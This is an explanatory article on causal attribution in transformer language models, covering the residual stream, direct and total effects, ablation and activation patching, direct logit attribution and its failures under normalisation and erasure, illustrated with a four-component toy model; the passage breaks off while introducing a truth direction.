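# Attributing causal effects to components that write into a shared residual subspace in neural networks

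## The residual stream and the attribution problem

Causal attribution in neural networks means identifying which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. It is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Engineers design a large language model's training process but not the mechanisms that result, so a researcher who wants to know why a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" has to look for those mechanisms inside the model. This is difficult because all the parts of a typical language model add their outputs to one running total, and several often add to the same portion of it. The total alone does not show which part contributed what, and even a full list of the contributions does not show which of them the behaviour depends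 on.

### One running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and is made up of many simple units called neurons. At the end, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector at a position into a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token.

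The layers do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each one reads it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back through a second linear map. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this fact, and most later work has taken over their picture. They call the running vector at each position the residual stream. The design itself is older, as they point out. Their contribution was a way of looking at it, as a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. After n components have acted, the stream at one position is

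x = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where x₀ is the embedding and cᵢ is the vector that component i adds, its write. A component here can be an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron, provided that nobody counts the same output twice.

The attention heads in a layer can be counted as separate components because their outputs add. Standard descriptions stack the heads' result vectors r₁, r₂, … and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into blocks W₁, W₂, …, one for each head, so the product becomes the sum W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …. An MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) gives each neuron's contribution as its activation, a single number, times that neuron's row of the output weights. A neuron therefore always writes along the same line, and only the amount and sign vary with the input. A head can also vary the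 direction of its write. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) expresses this write as a weighted sum over token positions, where the attention weights set how much each position counts and the head's value and output matrices transform what the stream holds there.

The equation for x is exact, however complicated the computation inside each component. But its terms depend on one another, which causes much of the difficulty with attribution. A later component computes its output from a stream that already includes the earlier writes, so a change to c₂ may also change c₉.

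In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads and layers. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span more than one layer. Attributing an effect to one head therefore identifies a part of the architecture, which may not match a part of the algorithm the network has learned.

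### Writing into the same directions

Most behaviours involve only a small part of the stream. To isolate that part, take k directions of the d-dimensional stream, at right angles to one another and each of length one, and make them the columns of a matrix U, so that UᵀU is the identity. The matrix P = UUᵀ then projects any vector onto the subspace that these directions span. Component i's write into the subspace is Pcᵢ, and because projection is linear the sum survives it:

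Px = Px₀ + Pc₁ + Pc₂ + … + Pcₙ

When k = 1, U is a single unit vector u, and each write into the subspace reduces to one signed number, uᵀcᵢ. The choice of basis within the subspace makes no difference, because rotating the columns of U by an orthogonal matrix Q gives UQQᵀUᵀ, which is P again. This suits the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues note has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. A subspace that some components write to and others read from has a significance that an individual coordinate of the stream, such as the 400th, lacks.

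A subspace is shared if several components have a sizeable Pcᵢ. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of attention heads that write information about token position. The twenty strongest directions captured 88 percent of the variance in the position-related part of their combined output. Shared subspaces can be much smaller. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined pairs of heads in which the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. When the earlier head influenced the later head's query (what it looks for) or value (what it copies), the signal fitted into one or two dimensions. The same search found no such small channel when the influence ran through the keys, which queries are matched against.

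One reason components overlap is that the stream is crowded, even though it has hundreds or even tens of thousands of dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, and just as many neurons in later layers have yet to read from it. Information also stays in a subspace until a later layer removes it, which leaves even less free space.

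*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same research programme, shows how a network might work despite such a shortage. The researchers trained very small networks to represent many features (properties of the input) in few dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when all five were active most of the time. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored more of them, in directions no longer at right angles, which the paper calls superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which an active feature looks like a slight activation of features whose directions overlap with its own. So when a component writes one feature, its output also has a small projection onto the subspaces of others. The demonstration used synthetic data, however, and Elhage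 and colleagues say it is very unclear how far it generalises to real networks.

Overlap also arises because the output layer compares two candidate answers along one fixed direction of the stream, apart from a rescaling discussed below. Any component that directly affects the choice must write something along that direction, so all such components share at least that one dimension. Still, a given pair of components need not overlap. A head operates on a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can easily write to disjoint ones, so overlap has to be measured in each case.

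Once components have written to the subspace, the sum of their writes does not determine how much each one contributed. If two components write before a reader acts, adding a vector v to the first write and subtracting v from the second leaves the stream unchanged, so the reader gets the same input and behaves the same way. For example, writes of four and one have the same effect downstream as writes of one and four.

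This limits what the network itself can use, but it constrains researchers much less, because they can store every output as the model runs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) stresses that the input of every reader decomposes exactly into contributions from identifiable writers. Having all these contributions does not settle which writers are responsible for a result, because responsibility concerns what would have happened if a contribution had been different.

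### Direct and total effects

Measuring a causal effect requires a numerical outcome. This readout, R, will usually be the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers, say "Rome" and "Paris". It equals the difference between their logits, since converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this readout more than the other common ones. It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, and it is nearly linear in the stream, so each write adds its own contribution. If w is the direction along which the output layer compares the two answers, a write cᵢ at the final position contributes wᵀcᵢ/σ.

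Before the unembedding, the rescaling just mentioned divides the stream by σ, a measure of the stream's overall size that depends on all the writes together. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) keeps σ at its value from the ordinary run, so the contributions add up exactly.

They also take over from the theory of causality the notation do(cᵢ = cᵢ′), which means: run the model, but force component i to output cᵢ′ in place of whatever it would have computed. Two effects of such an intervention need separate names. The total effect is the change in the readout when all later components respond to the altered stream:

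TEᵢ = R with do(cᵢ = cᵢ′) − R in the ordinary run

The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps the output it had in the ordinary run. Only the altered write itself then reaches the readout, and the effect is simply

DEᵢ = wᵀ(cᵢ′ − cᵢ)/σ

Both are negative when the intervention lowers the readout. With σ fixed, the relation between them is easy to derive. Under the total effect each later component j writes some cⱼ′ where it would have written cⱼ, and all these changes land in the same sum:

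TEᵢ = DEᵢ + the sum of wᵀ(cⱼ′ − cⱼ)/σ over all later components j

The added sum is the indirect effect. It can work against the direct effect, and when the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can make a large total effect look negligible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat this as a practical hazard for fast methods that estimate effects from gradients. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also objects that a plain derivative of the readout with respect to a component's output combines the direct and indirect effects. It adds that direct effects may skip many layers because of the residual stream. A write at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the answer, since an attention head must first carry it to the position where the answer is read.

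To measure a component's direct effect, one runs the model to the end, subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream and adds the replacement. *Successor Heads* (2023) did this for an attention head that steps through ordered sequences such as the days of the week. The head's score for this task was 33 percent by direct effect and 30 percent by total effect, so the distinction hardly mattered here, but the two measures may not agree as closely for other components.

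### Ablation and activation patching

Three common kinds of ablation differ in the replacement cᵢ′ they use. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation inserts the output that the same component produced on another input. This guarantees a value the component actually produces, but a single draw is noisy; McGrath and colleagues averaged over draws from 15 alternative prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats all three as members of one family and adds a fourth, which uses the replacement that leaves the smallest loss in performance. The choice matters because ablation both removes what the component supplied and inserts a value that may do harm of its own.

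In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses the other input so that the two prompts differ in one respect, for example "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, replaced by its saved counterpart. If the readout moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that deals only with the language or the type of question would produce much the same output in either run, and patching it would have little effect. Zeroing the component, by contrast, would disturb everything it does. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching lets researchers choose which information to change while controlling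 for the rest. If the Louvre prompt is replaced with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure finds activations that carry information about the prompt's language instead.

Patching an activation from the contrasting prompt into the original one tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the two tests can give different results.

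The literature uses its terms loosely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses "activation patching" and "resample ablation" interchangeably, though it notes that "ablation" usually suggests deleting something and "patching" suggests editing it. The two procedures are the same when the replacement activations come from a chosen contrast prompt. The paper also lists the decisions that any such experiment involves, including how finely to divide the network, which token positions to alter and what value to put in. Two studies that both report "the effect of ablating head 7" may therefore have measured different things.

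Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of the average effect of such a patch over many pairs of prompts. Measuring this for every component takes a lot of compute, because each intervention needs its own run of the model, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Three questions that sound alike

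"Which component is responsible?" can now mean at least three things. The first is which component wrote most into the shared subspace, which can be determined from the sizes of the vectors Pcᵢ in a single run without intervention. The second is which component's removal changes the readout, which requires an ablation to measure the total effect. The third is which component carries the information that makes the model answer differently on two prompts, which requires patching between them.

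Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A component may supply a large, constant amount that the model needs to produce its answer, yet contribute nothing to the difference between one prompt and another. Similarly, a fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why the fire started today rather than yesterday, because it was present on both days.

In real models, what a component writes can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared the components that seemed to write most along a chosen direction with the attention heads whose removal damaged the behaviour. In four models, none of the eight writers was among those heads, and the writers later failed the paper's own controls. McGrath and colleagues found that contributions to the output and effects of ablation disagreed in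 most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, largely because later layers compensated for the ablation. They leave open whether responsibility lies with the component that has the effect in the intact network or with those that compensate after its removal.

### A model with four components

A toy model small enough to work out by hand separates these questions. It has one shared direction, a unit vector u, so every write is a single number. Each prompt is either a target prompt (s = 1) or a contrast prompt (s = 0). Components A and B write along u first, followed by C and E.

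| Component | What it responds to | Its write along u |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing; its output is constant | +6 |
| B | the prompt type s | b = 2s |
| C, a backup | s and B's write b | 0.75 · max(0, 2s − b) |
| E | A's write | −0.5 times A's write |

C fills three quarters of any gap between 2s and what B has actually written. As long as B works normally there is no gap, and C writes nothing. The readout is the sum of the four writes minus a fixed offset of 3:

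R = A + B + C + E − 3

In a real transformer, a later component reads the whole stream, so it can isolate an earlier component's write only if that component also wrote in another direction. The toy model assumes that A and B do this. The readout excludes these extra writes, which change along with the main ones. The toy model also omits the rescaling by σ. Without any intervention, R = 2 on target prompts and R = 0 on contrast prompts.

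## Ranking components by the size of their writes

The quickest way to look for the components behind a behaviour is to run the model once, record every write, and sort the components by how much each one put into the shared subspace. This takes much less time than interventions do. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, on a model with 8 billion parameters, scoring all the components on one example took about ten seconds, while patching them one at a time took about thirty minutes. But there are several ways to define the size of a write, and they can rank the same components differently.

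### Measures of size

When the shared subspace has one dimension, the simplest measure is the signed projection uᵀcᵢ, whose sign shows which way along u the write moves the stream. With more dimensions there is no single sign, and the usual choice is the length of the write inside the subspace,

‖Pcᵢ‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₖ²), where aⱼ = uⱼᵀcᵢ

and uⱼ is the jth column of U. Length discards direction. Two writes of length 5 could reinforce each other to make 10, cancel to make nothing, or, if they lie at right angles, combine to make about 7.

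Both measures can be large for a component that does the same thing on every prompt. To find what distinguishes one type of prompt from another, researchers compare a component's writes on the two types:

Δᵢ = average of uᵀcᵢ over target prompts − average of uᵀcᵢ over contrast prompts

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) scores attention heads this way, using the direction that separates two answers in the output layer as u. In a subspace with more than one dimension, one has to subtract the average vectors for the two types of prompt before measuring the length, because a component might write vectors of equal length on both types but in different directions.

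*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also scores components by the difference between their outputs on two contrasting prompts, and its scores sum to the total difference along the chosen direction u. The paper recommends scoring a component's internal output o, before the output matrix W maps it into the stream, arguing that projecting in the stream adds noise. But for a plain inner product, the two calculations give the same result, because uᵀ(Wo) = (Wᵀu)ᵀo.

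Direct logit attribution takes its direction w from the output layer and scores component i as wᵀcᵢ/σ. Apart from the sign, this is the direct effect of zero ablation with σ fixed. Researchers also compute it for the logit of a single token, with w as that token's output direction.

In the toy model, the readout gives every write along u a weight of one and there is no rescaling, so direct logit attribution equals the signed projection.

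| Component | Write on target prompts | Size on target prompts | Write on contrast prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | 6 | +6 | 0 |
| B | +2 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The components rank A, E, B, C by write size. A and E are also the top two on contrast prompts, where the readout is 0 instead of 2, so their high rank doesn't explain the change in the readout. The difference measure identifies only B, whose difference of 2 accounts for the whole change.

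C scores zero on every measure because it writes only when B falls short. In a record of ordinary runs, it is indistinguishable from a component that never does anything.

### The final normalisation

Direct logit attribution depends on the scale σ, which comes from the normalisation step before the output layer. In many transformers this step is LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the stream's d entries, σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero), γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A common variant, RMSNorm, does not subtract μ. Researchers can absorb μ, γ and β into the neighbouring matrices, but not the division by σ, which varies with the input.

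The usual solution is to freeze σ at its value from the ordinary run, as McGrath and colleagues do. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this leaves the result of that run unchanged. Freezing becomes an assumption when someone uses a contribution to predict what would happen without the component. Removing a write c changes the scale to some σ′, and the readout then falls by

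wᵀx/σ − wᵀ(x − c)/σ′ = wᵀc/σ + wᵀ(x − c) · (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The first term on the right is the direct logit attribution, and the second is the effect that freezing the scale omits. Suppose that wᵀx = 10, the component supplies 2 of that, and the scale σ is 2. The readout is 5 and the component's attribution is 1. If removing the component also lowers the scale to 1.8, the new readout is 8/1.8, or about 4.44, so the readout falls by only 0.56. A component with zero attribution can still have an effect. If a large write is at right angles to w, it adds nothing to the 10, but if removing it lowers the scale to 1.8, the readout rises from 5 to about 5.56. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the relation as zero-sum, since a larger write from one component shrinks the contributions of all the others.

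In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,000 sequences of text. For every attention head, they computed the direct logit attribution, then subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the logit, letting the scale change. The average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent.

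They then fine-tuned the model while replacing its normalisation steps, one after another, with division by a constant. In the resulting model the discrepancy was exactly zero, as the algebra requires. A copy that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation had a discrepancy of 58 percent, so the extra training alone did not help.

Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of one token. A difference between two logits is probably less sensitive to a change of scale, which multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor and so shifts them most when they are far from zero. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports a typical target logit of −77.8 for GPT-2. If removing some components enlarged every logit by 5 percent, this one would drop to −81.7, an apparent loss of 3.9, while a lead of 2 over a rival token would grow to 2.1. Oskin found that the target's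 raw logit and its lead over the strongest rival often disagreed about whether a removal had helped or harmed the prediction. In GPT-2 they disagreed in 39 percent of cases at the median number of components removed, so Oskin uses the lead to measure damage.

A first-order approximation of the normalisation is better than freezing its scale. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) leaves the normalisation out of a short derivation because such an approximation can stand in for it. This is compatible with the 49 percent error from freezing, since a first-order approximation includes a term for the change in σ, which a frozen scale omits.

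### Squared sizes do not add

It is tempting to report that a component supplies some percentage of what is in the subspace. Squared length is a natural basis for such a figure, because variance and energy are squared quantities. But the squared length of a sum is

‖ΣPcᵢ‖² = Σ‖Pcᵢ‖² + 2 Σ (Pcᵢ)ᵀ(Pcⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different components. These cross terms vanish only if the writes are at right angles or happen to cancel out across pairs. They are positive for a pair of writes that reinforce each other and negative for a pair that oppose each other, and each belongs to two components at once.

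On a target prompt in the toy model, the writes 6, 2, 0 and −3 sum to 5, so the squared total is 25. The individual squares are 36, 4, 0 and 9, which sum to 49. The cross terms contribute the remaining −24. Dividing A's square, 36, by the squared total gives A a share of 144 percent.

The results of dividing the cross terms between the components depend on the rule for dividing them. If each member of a pair gets half of their cross term, A is credited with 30, B with 10 and E with −15. If the components are instead added in the order in which they write, and each is credited with the change in the squared total, A gets 36, B gets 28 and E gets −39. In the reverse order, E gets 9, B gets −8 and A gets 24. The credits sum to 25 under all three rules, but B's credit can be 10, 28 or −8, and there is no arithmetic reason to prefer any of the rules.

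Signed projections avoid this problem because they add without cross terms. They can still cancel, so a component's percentage depends on whether the total is net or absolute. A's write of 6 is 120 percent of the net total of 5 but 55 percent of the absolute total of 11.

Choosing between net and absolute contributions greatly changes the number of components counted in real models. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and split it into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Across 115 predictions, the median number of components needed to reach 90 percent of the total was 53 for the net contribution to the predicted token and 23,971 for the sum of absolute contributions. In twelve models that other groups had trained, the net count ranged from 31 to 330 and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394.

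Oskin argues that the smaller count is the right one because the opposing contributions mostly cancel and do not form a rival circuit. That is reasonable for describing the final logit, but when two components' contributions cancel, either component may still matter if only one is removed. Oskin also notes that other researchers have found a limit on the net count. When a method traces contributions back through many layers and divides by a net total at each step, the effect of small totals compounds and can make the ranking no better than chance.

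### Size compared with causal effect

Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training. Its output layer is a single weight vector, so attribution only requires projecting each component's write onto that vector. Both models have 32 layers, or 64 components if each layer's attention and MLP are counted separately. In Skywork, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 198 of 200 response pairs in each of three categories.

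For the comparison, Nadaf took one pair per category and replaced each component's activations on the preferred response with those from the rejected response. The table gives the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the absolute patching effects, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
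| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two MLPs had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 units, followed by the first attention layer at 6.09.

Nadaf attributes the pattern to redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for a late MLP but nothing downstream can replace an early layer. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result for the final MLP, because no component comes after it to compensate. A write that is large but nearly identical for both responses would produce the observed pattern, as A's write does in the toy model. The strong effect of the early layers may also be partly due to the procedure. Attribution covered only the last token position, while patching replaced activations at every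 position. Patching the first MLP therefore altered information about the whole response, on which all later layers depend.

The correlations are imprecise. Each comes from one pair of responses, as Nadaf acknowledges, and a few extreme components can dominate it. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, but the rank correlation was only +0.125. The experiment gives good reason not to use attribution in place of patching, but it is weak evidence that components with large writes generally have small effects.

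Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, found a similar mismatch in a different architecture. In a standard transformer, each write enters the residual stream with a weight of one. In Block Attention Residuals (Block AttnRes), each attention layer and MLP receives a weighted average of earlier states. The model learns how to set the weights, which sum to one, so a researcher can read off what share of the input comes from each source.

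Javadov tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 200 prompts that required it to retrieve the value paired with a key. To remove a source, he set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they summed to one. He measured the effect of each removal by how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. "Blocks" in the table are groups of consecutive layers.

| Source | Share of attention input | Cost of removal from attention | Share of MLP input | Cost of removal from MLPs |
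|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older finished blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

The source with the largest share did not have the largest effect in either case. The mismatch was greatest in the MLPs, where the embedding supplied less than half as much of the input as the current block, but removing it had five times the effect. The latest finished block supplied nearly a tenth of the input in both cases but had no detectable effect in either.

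Using shares to measure size could explain part of the mismatch. A weight of 0.6 on a short vector can contribute less than a weight of 0.2 on a long one. Scaling up the remaining sources also means that removing one has little effect if the others carry the same information, a limitation that Javadov points out. The evidence comes from one trained model, which answered 54 percent of four-choice questions correctly, and from one artificial task.

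Oskin's experiments are the most favourable to size rankings. Oskin removed the components with the largest signed contributions to a predicted token and compared the fall in that token's logit with the sum of the contributions removed. The fall was 0.42 times the sum for the top 4 components, 0.50 times for the top 16 and 0.47 times for the top 64. Attribution therefore overstated the effect of removal by a factor of about two, but predicted its direction correctly.

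Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, whose outputs change after the removal. The final normalisation may also contribute, since this comparison used the raw logit. The typical target logit in this model was 12.3, so if the removals shrank the stream and normalisation then raised every logit by 5 percent, the target would regain about 0.6.

### Ranking as a shortlist

A size ranking measures how much each component contributed to the stream in a completed run. If the contributions keep their signs and the scale is frozen, they account exactly for the final logit. How useful the ranking is for finding causes depends on how closely this account predicts the effect of an intervention. Li and colleagues give a condition that bounds the error of this prediction. Let F be the sum of the differences Δᵢ for a set of heads. If the ablated model's results, in the relevant averages,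 always stay within ε of those obtained by subtracting the heads' contributions, then ablating the heads reduces the difference in readout between target and contrast prompts by an amount within ε of F.

They stress that ε can be large even though the residual stream is additive. It includes the change of scale and the responses of all later components, including C's response to the loss of B. The same ε is also a bigger problem when the behaviour is weak, because ε has to be small relative to the difference in readout being explained.

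The ranking also has to be stable across prompts. Li and colleagues show that with n independent pairs of prompts, H heads and a permitted failure probability δ, the error in every head's average score is at most

η = ν√(2 ln(2H/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ν bounds the spread of the scores from pair to pair. A cut-off after the top m heads is reliable if the gap between head m and the next one exceeds 2η. For 384 heads, 100 pairs and a 5 percent chance of failure, the gap must exceed about 0.88ν. That is a demanding requirement in a long list where neighbouring scores are close, so a generous cut-off is safer than a tight one.

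The researchers changed the proportions of two symbols in a prompt to Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 384 heads, and measured how the model's preference between two words shifted. Attribution eliminated only half of the heads, leaving 192. Single-head interventions then reduced these to 48, and a search over joint interventions narrowed them to the final 1 to 12. Ablating these heads removed between 66 and 92 percent of the shift, compared with 2 to 7 percent for random heads from the same layers. Because the final heads were selected using interventions, these results support the whole procedure and not the ranking alone.

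Oskin tests this more directly by selecting components for removal by rank alone. Removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 or fewer at random changed at most 5 percent. Oskin also divided the fall in the target's logit by the average absolute change in all the other logits, so a higher ratio means a more targeted effect. For the top 16 components, the ratio was 5.1 when they were ranked by signed contribution, 3.0 by activation size and 2.9 by absolute contribution. Absolute rankings give lower ratios because they include components that push strongly against the target, and removing those can raise its logit.

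Even a good shortlist does not reliably identify a set of components that is sufficient on its own. Oskin searched for the smallest set that still produced the same token when every other component at that position was zeroed, and the median size was eight. Keeping the same number of components from the top of the contribution ranking preserved the token on only 7 percent of predictions, often because a kept component no longer received the inputs it needed. By contrast, *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that direct logit attribution selected many more components than patching did in a transformer trained to find mathematical formulas that fit data. The researchers could not find a principled cutoff.

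A shortlist from direct logit attribution is most dependable when the components of interest write directly to the output and the prompts isolate the behaviour. It can miss an early component that acts through later ones, and it can include a write that later components cancel or erase. Loosening the cut-off will not reveal a backup like C, but removing a leading component and recomputing the ranking can. For example, C writes 1.5 when B's write is set to zero on a target prompt.

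## Writes that later components cancel or erase

Size rankings also fail when components write in opposite directions along the same line. Two components may independently compute writes that push the readout opposite ways, or a later component may read an earlier write and add a negative multiple of it, which erases some or all of it from the stream. It may not be possible to distinguish independent cancellation from erasure using ordinary runs alone, but removing one of the components has different effects in the two cases.

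### Two versions of E

In the toy model, E's write of −3 erases half of A's write of 6. Setting A's write to zero on a target prompt also removes E's write, so R falls only from 2 to −1. In the earlier equation, A's direct effect is −6 and its indirect effect, through E, is +3, for a total effect of −3.

Now suppose E ignored A and always wrote −3. Every write in the ordinary run would be the same, but the interventions would give different results.

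| Write set to zero | Change in R if E reads A | Change in R if E always writes −3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −6 |
| E | +3 | +3 |
| A and E | −3 | −3 |

When E is independent of A, the separate effects add up to the joint effect, since −6 + 3 = −3. When E erases A's write, the separate effects sum to zero but the joint effect is still −3. In general, if A writes a and E erases part of it by writing −ka, the joint effect is lower than the sum of the separate effects by ka. Comparing the joint effect with this sum can reveal erasure in a real model, but a backup component or a change in the final scale can also make the two differ.

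Heads in the same layer cannot erase each other's writes, because neither receives the other's output. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyses a model with one layer and two heads, whose task is to read two names, one of them repeated, and output the other. The first head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the second's to the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's. The first head therefore raises both names' logits, and the second pushes the wrong name's logit back down. If the readout is the difference between the two logits, most of the first head's write drops out, however large it is.

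### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might free up space in the crowded residual stream by clearing what earlier components had written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a concrete case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked each component's output b through the model with the projection ratio

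PR(a, b) = aᵀb/‖b‖²

which measures how much of b is present in another vector a. If a is the stream at some later point, a ratio of 1 means that all of b is still there and 0 means that none of it is. If a is the output of another component, a ratio of −0.2 means that this component removes a fifth of b. These shares add up across components, because the ratio is linear in a.

On 300 samples of training text, one first-layer head, L0H2, stood out. It raised the ratio from about 0 to about 1 when it wrote, and the ratio stayed there until the end of the second layer. The ratio fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads wrote. Six of that layer's eight heads had consistently negative ratios, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of L0H2's output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70 to 113 percent, so the six heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written and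 left a negative remainder.

Heads with a fixed output in the direction opposite to L0H2's would also have negative projections. To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what those heads copied (their value input) and left it in place everywhere else. This is a path intervention, which changes a write only for selected components that read it. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the six heads' own median ratios moved close to zero. The researchers estimate that about 85 percent of the erasure in that layer depended on this path.

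Direct logit attribution counts L0H2's write as if it reached the output intact, and counts the erasing heads' output as a separate contribution with the opposite sign. To isolate the erasure, Janiak and colleagues kept only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. They then compared that part's attribution with L0H2's, measuring both on the difference between the model's top two predictions. The correlation was −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

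They then looked for prompts on which the attribution would be misleading. L0H2's output happened to align with the output directions of a few tokens, including "bottom" and "Church". One of the four prompts they constructed was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model completes it with "bottom", whose logit is 1.07 higher than that of "top". Attribution indicates that L0H2 favours "bottom". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead of the prompt, its attribution barely changed, while the same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other heads with high scores.

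Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions, but the experiment supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the head contributes nothing specific to the prompt. A constant write can still shift the logits on every prompt, as A's does. The evidence that little of L0H2's write survives comes from the projection measurements. The researchers chose the four tokens for their alignment with the head's output, so the examples show that attribution can fail in this way but not how often it does. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments tend to cancel out, and checking attributions with activation patching.

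### Erasing neurons

The GELU-4L result concerns one head in one small model. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a reason to expect erasure more widely. Many recent models use gated neurons, each of which writes

g(w_gateᵀx) · (w_inᵀx) · w_out

where g is a fixed curve that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises for positive ones. If w_out points the opposite way from w_in and the gate is open, the neuron subtracts a multiple of whatever the stream already holds along w_in. E does the same to A's write. Gerstner and Schütze compared these weight vectors in 12 models from six families. In every model, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers, where neurons tend to amplify what they detect, and negative in the last ones, where they tend to reduce it.

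This evidence comes from weights alone, so it does not establish how often the gates open on real text or which components' writes the neurons reduce. A slightly negative gate value reverses a neuron's effect, so the neuron amplifies what it would otherwise remove.

### Testing the part of a write that opposes a direction

A write usually has a part along the shared direction and a much larger part at right angles to it, and an ablation removes both. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, separated the two parts for a direction v that distinguishes true statements from false ones. To find v, Vicidomini took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", subtracted one sentence's final residual-stream vector from the other's at a given layer, and used the dominant direction of these differences. A sentence's truth score is its projection onto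 v. Readability is the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

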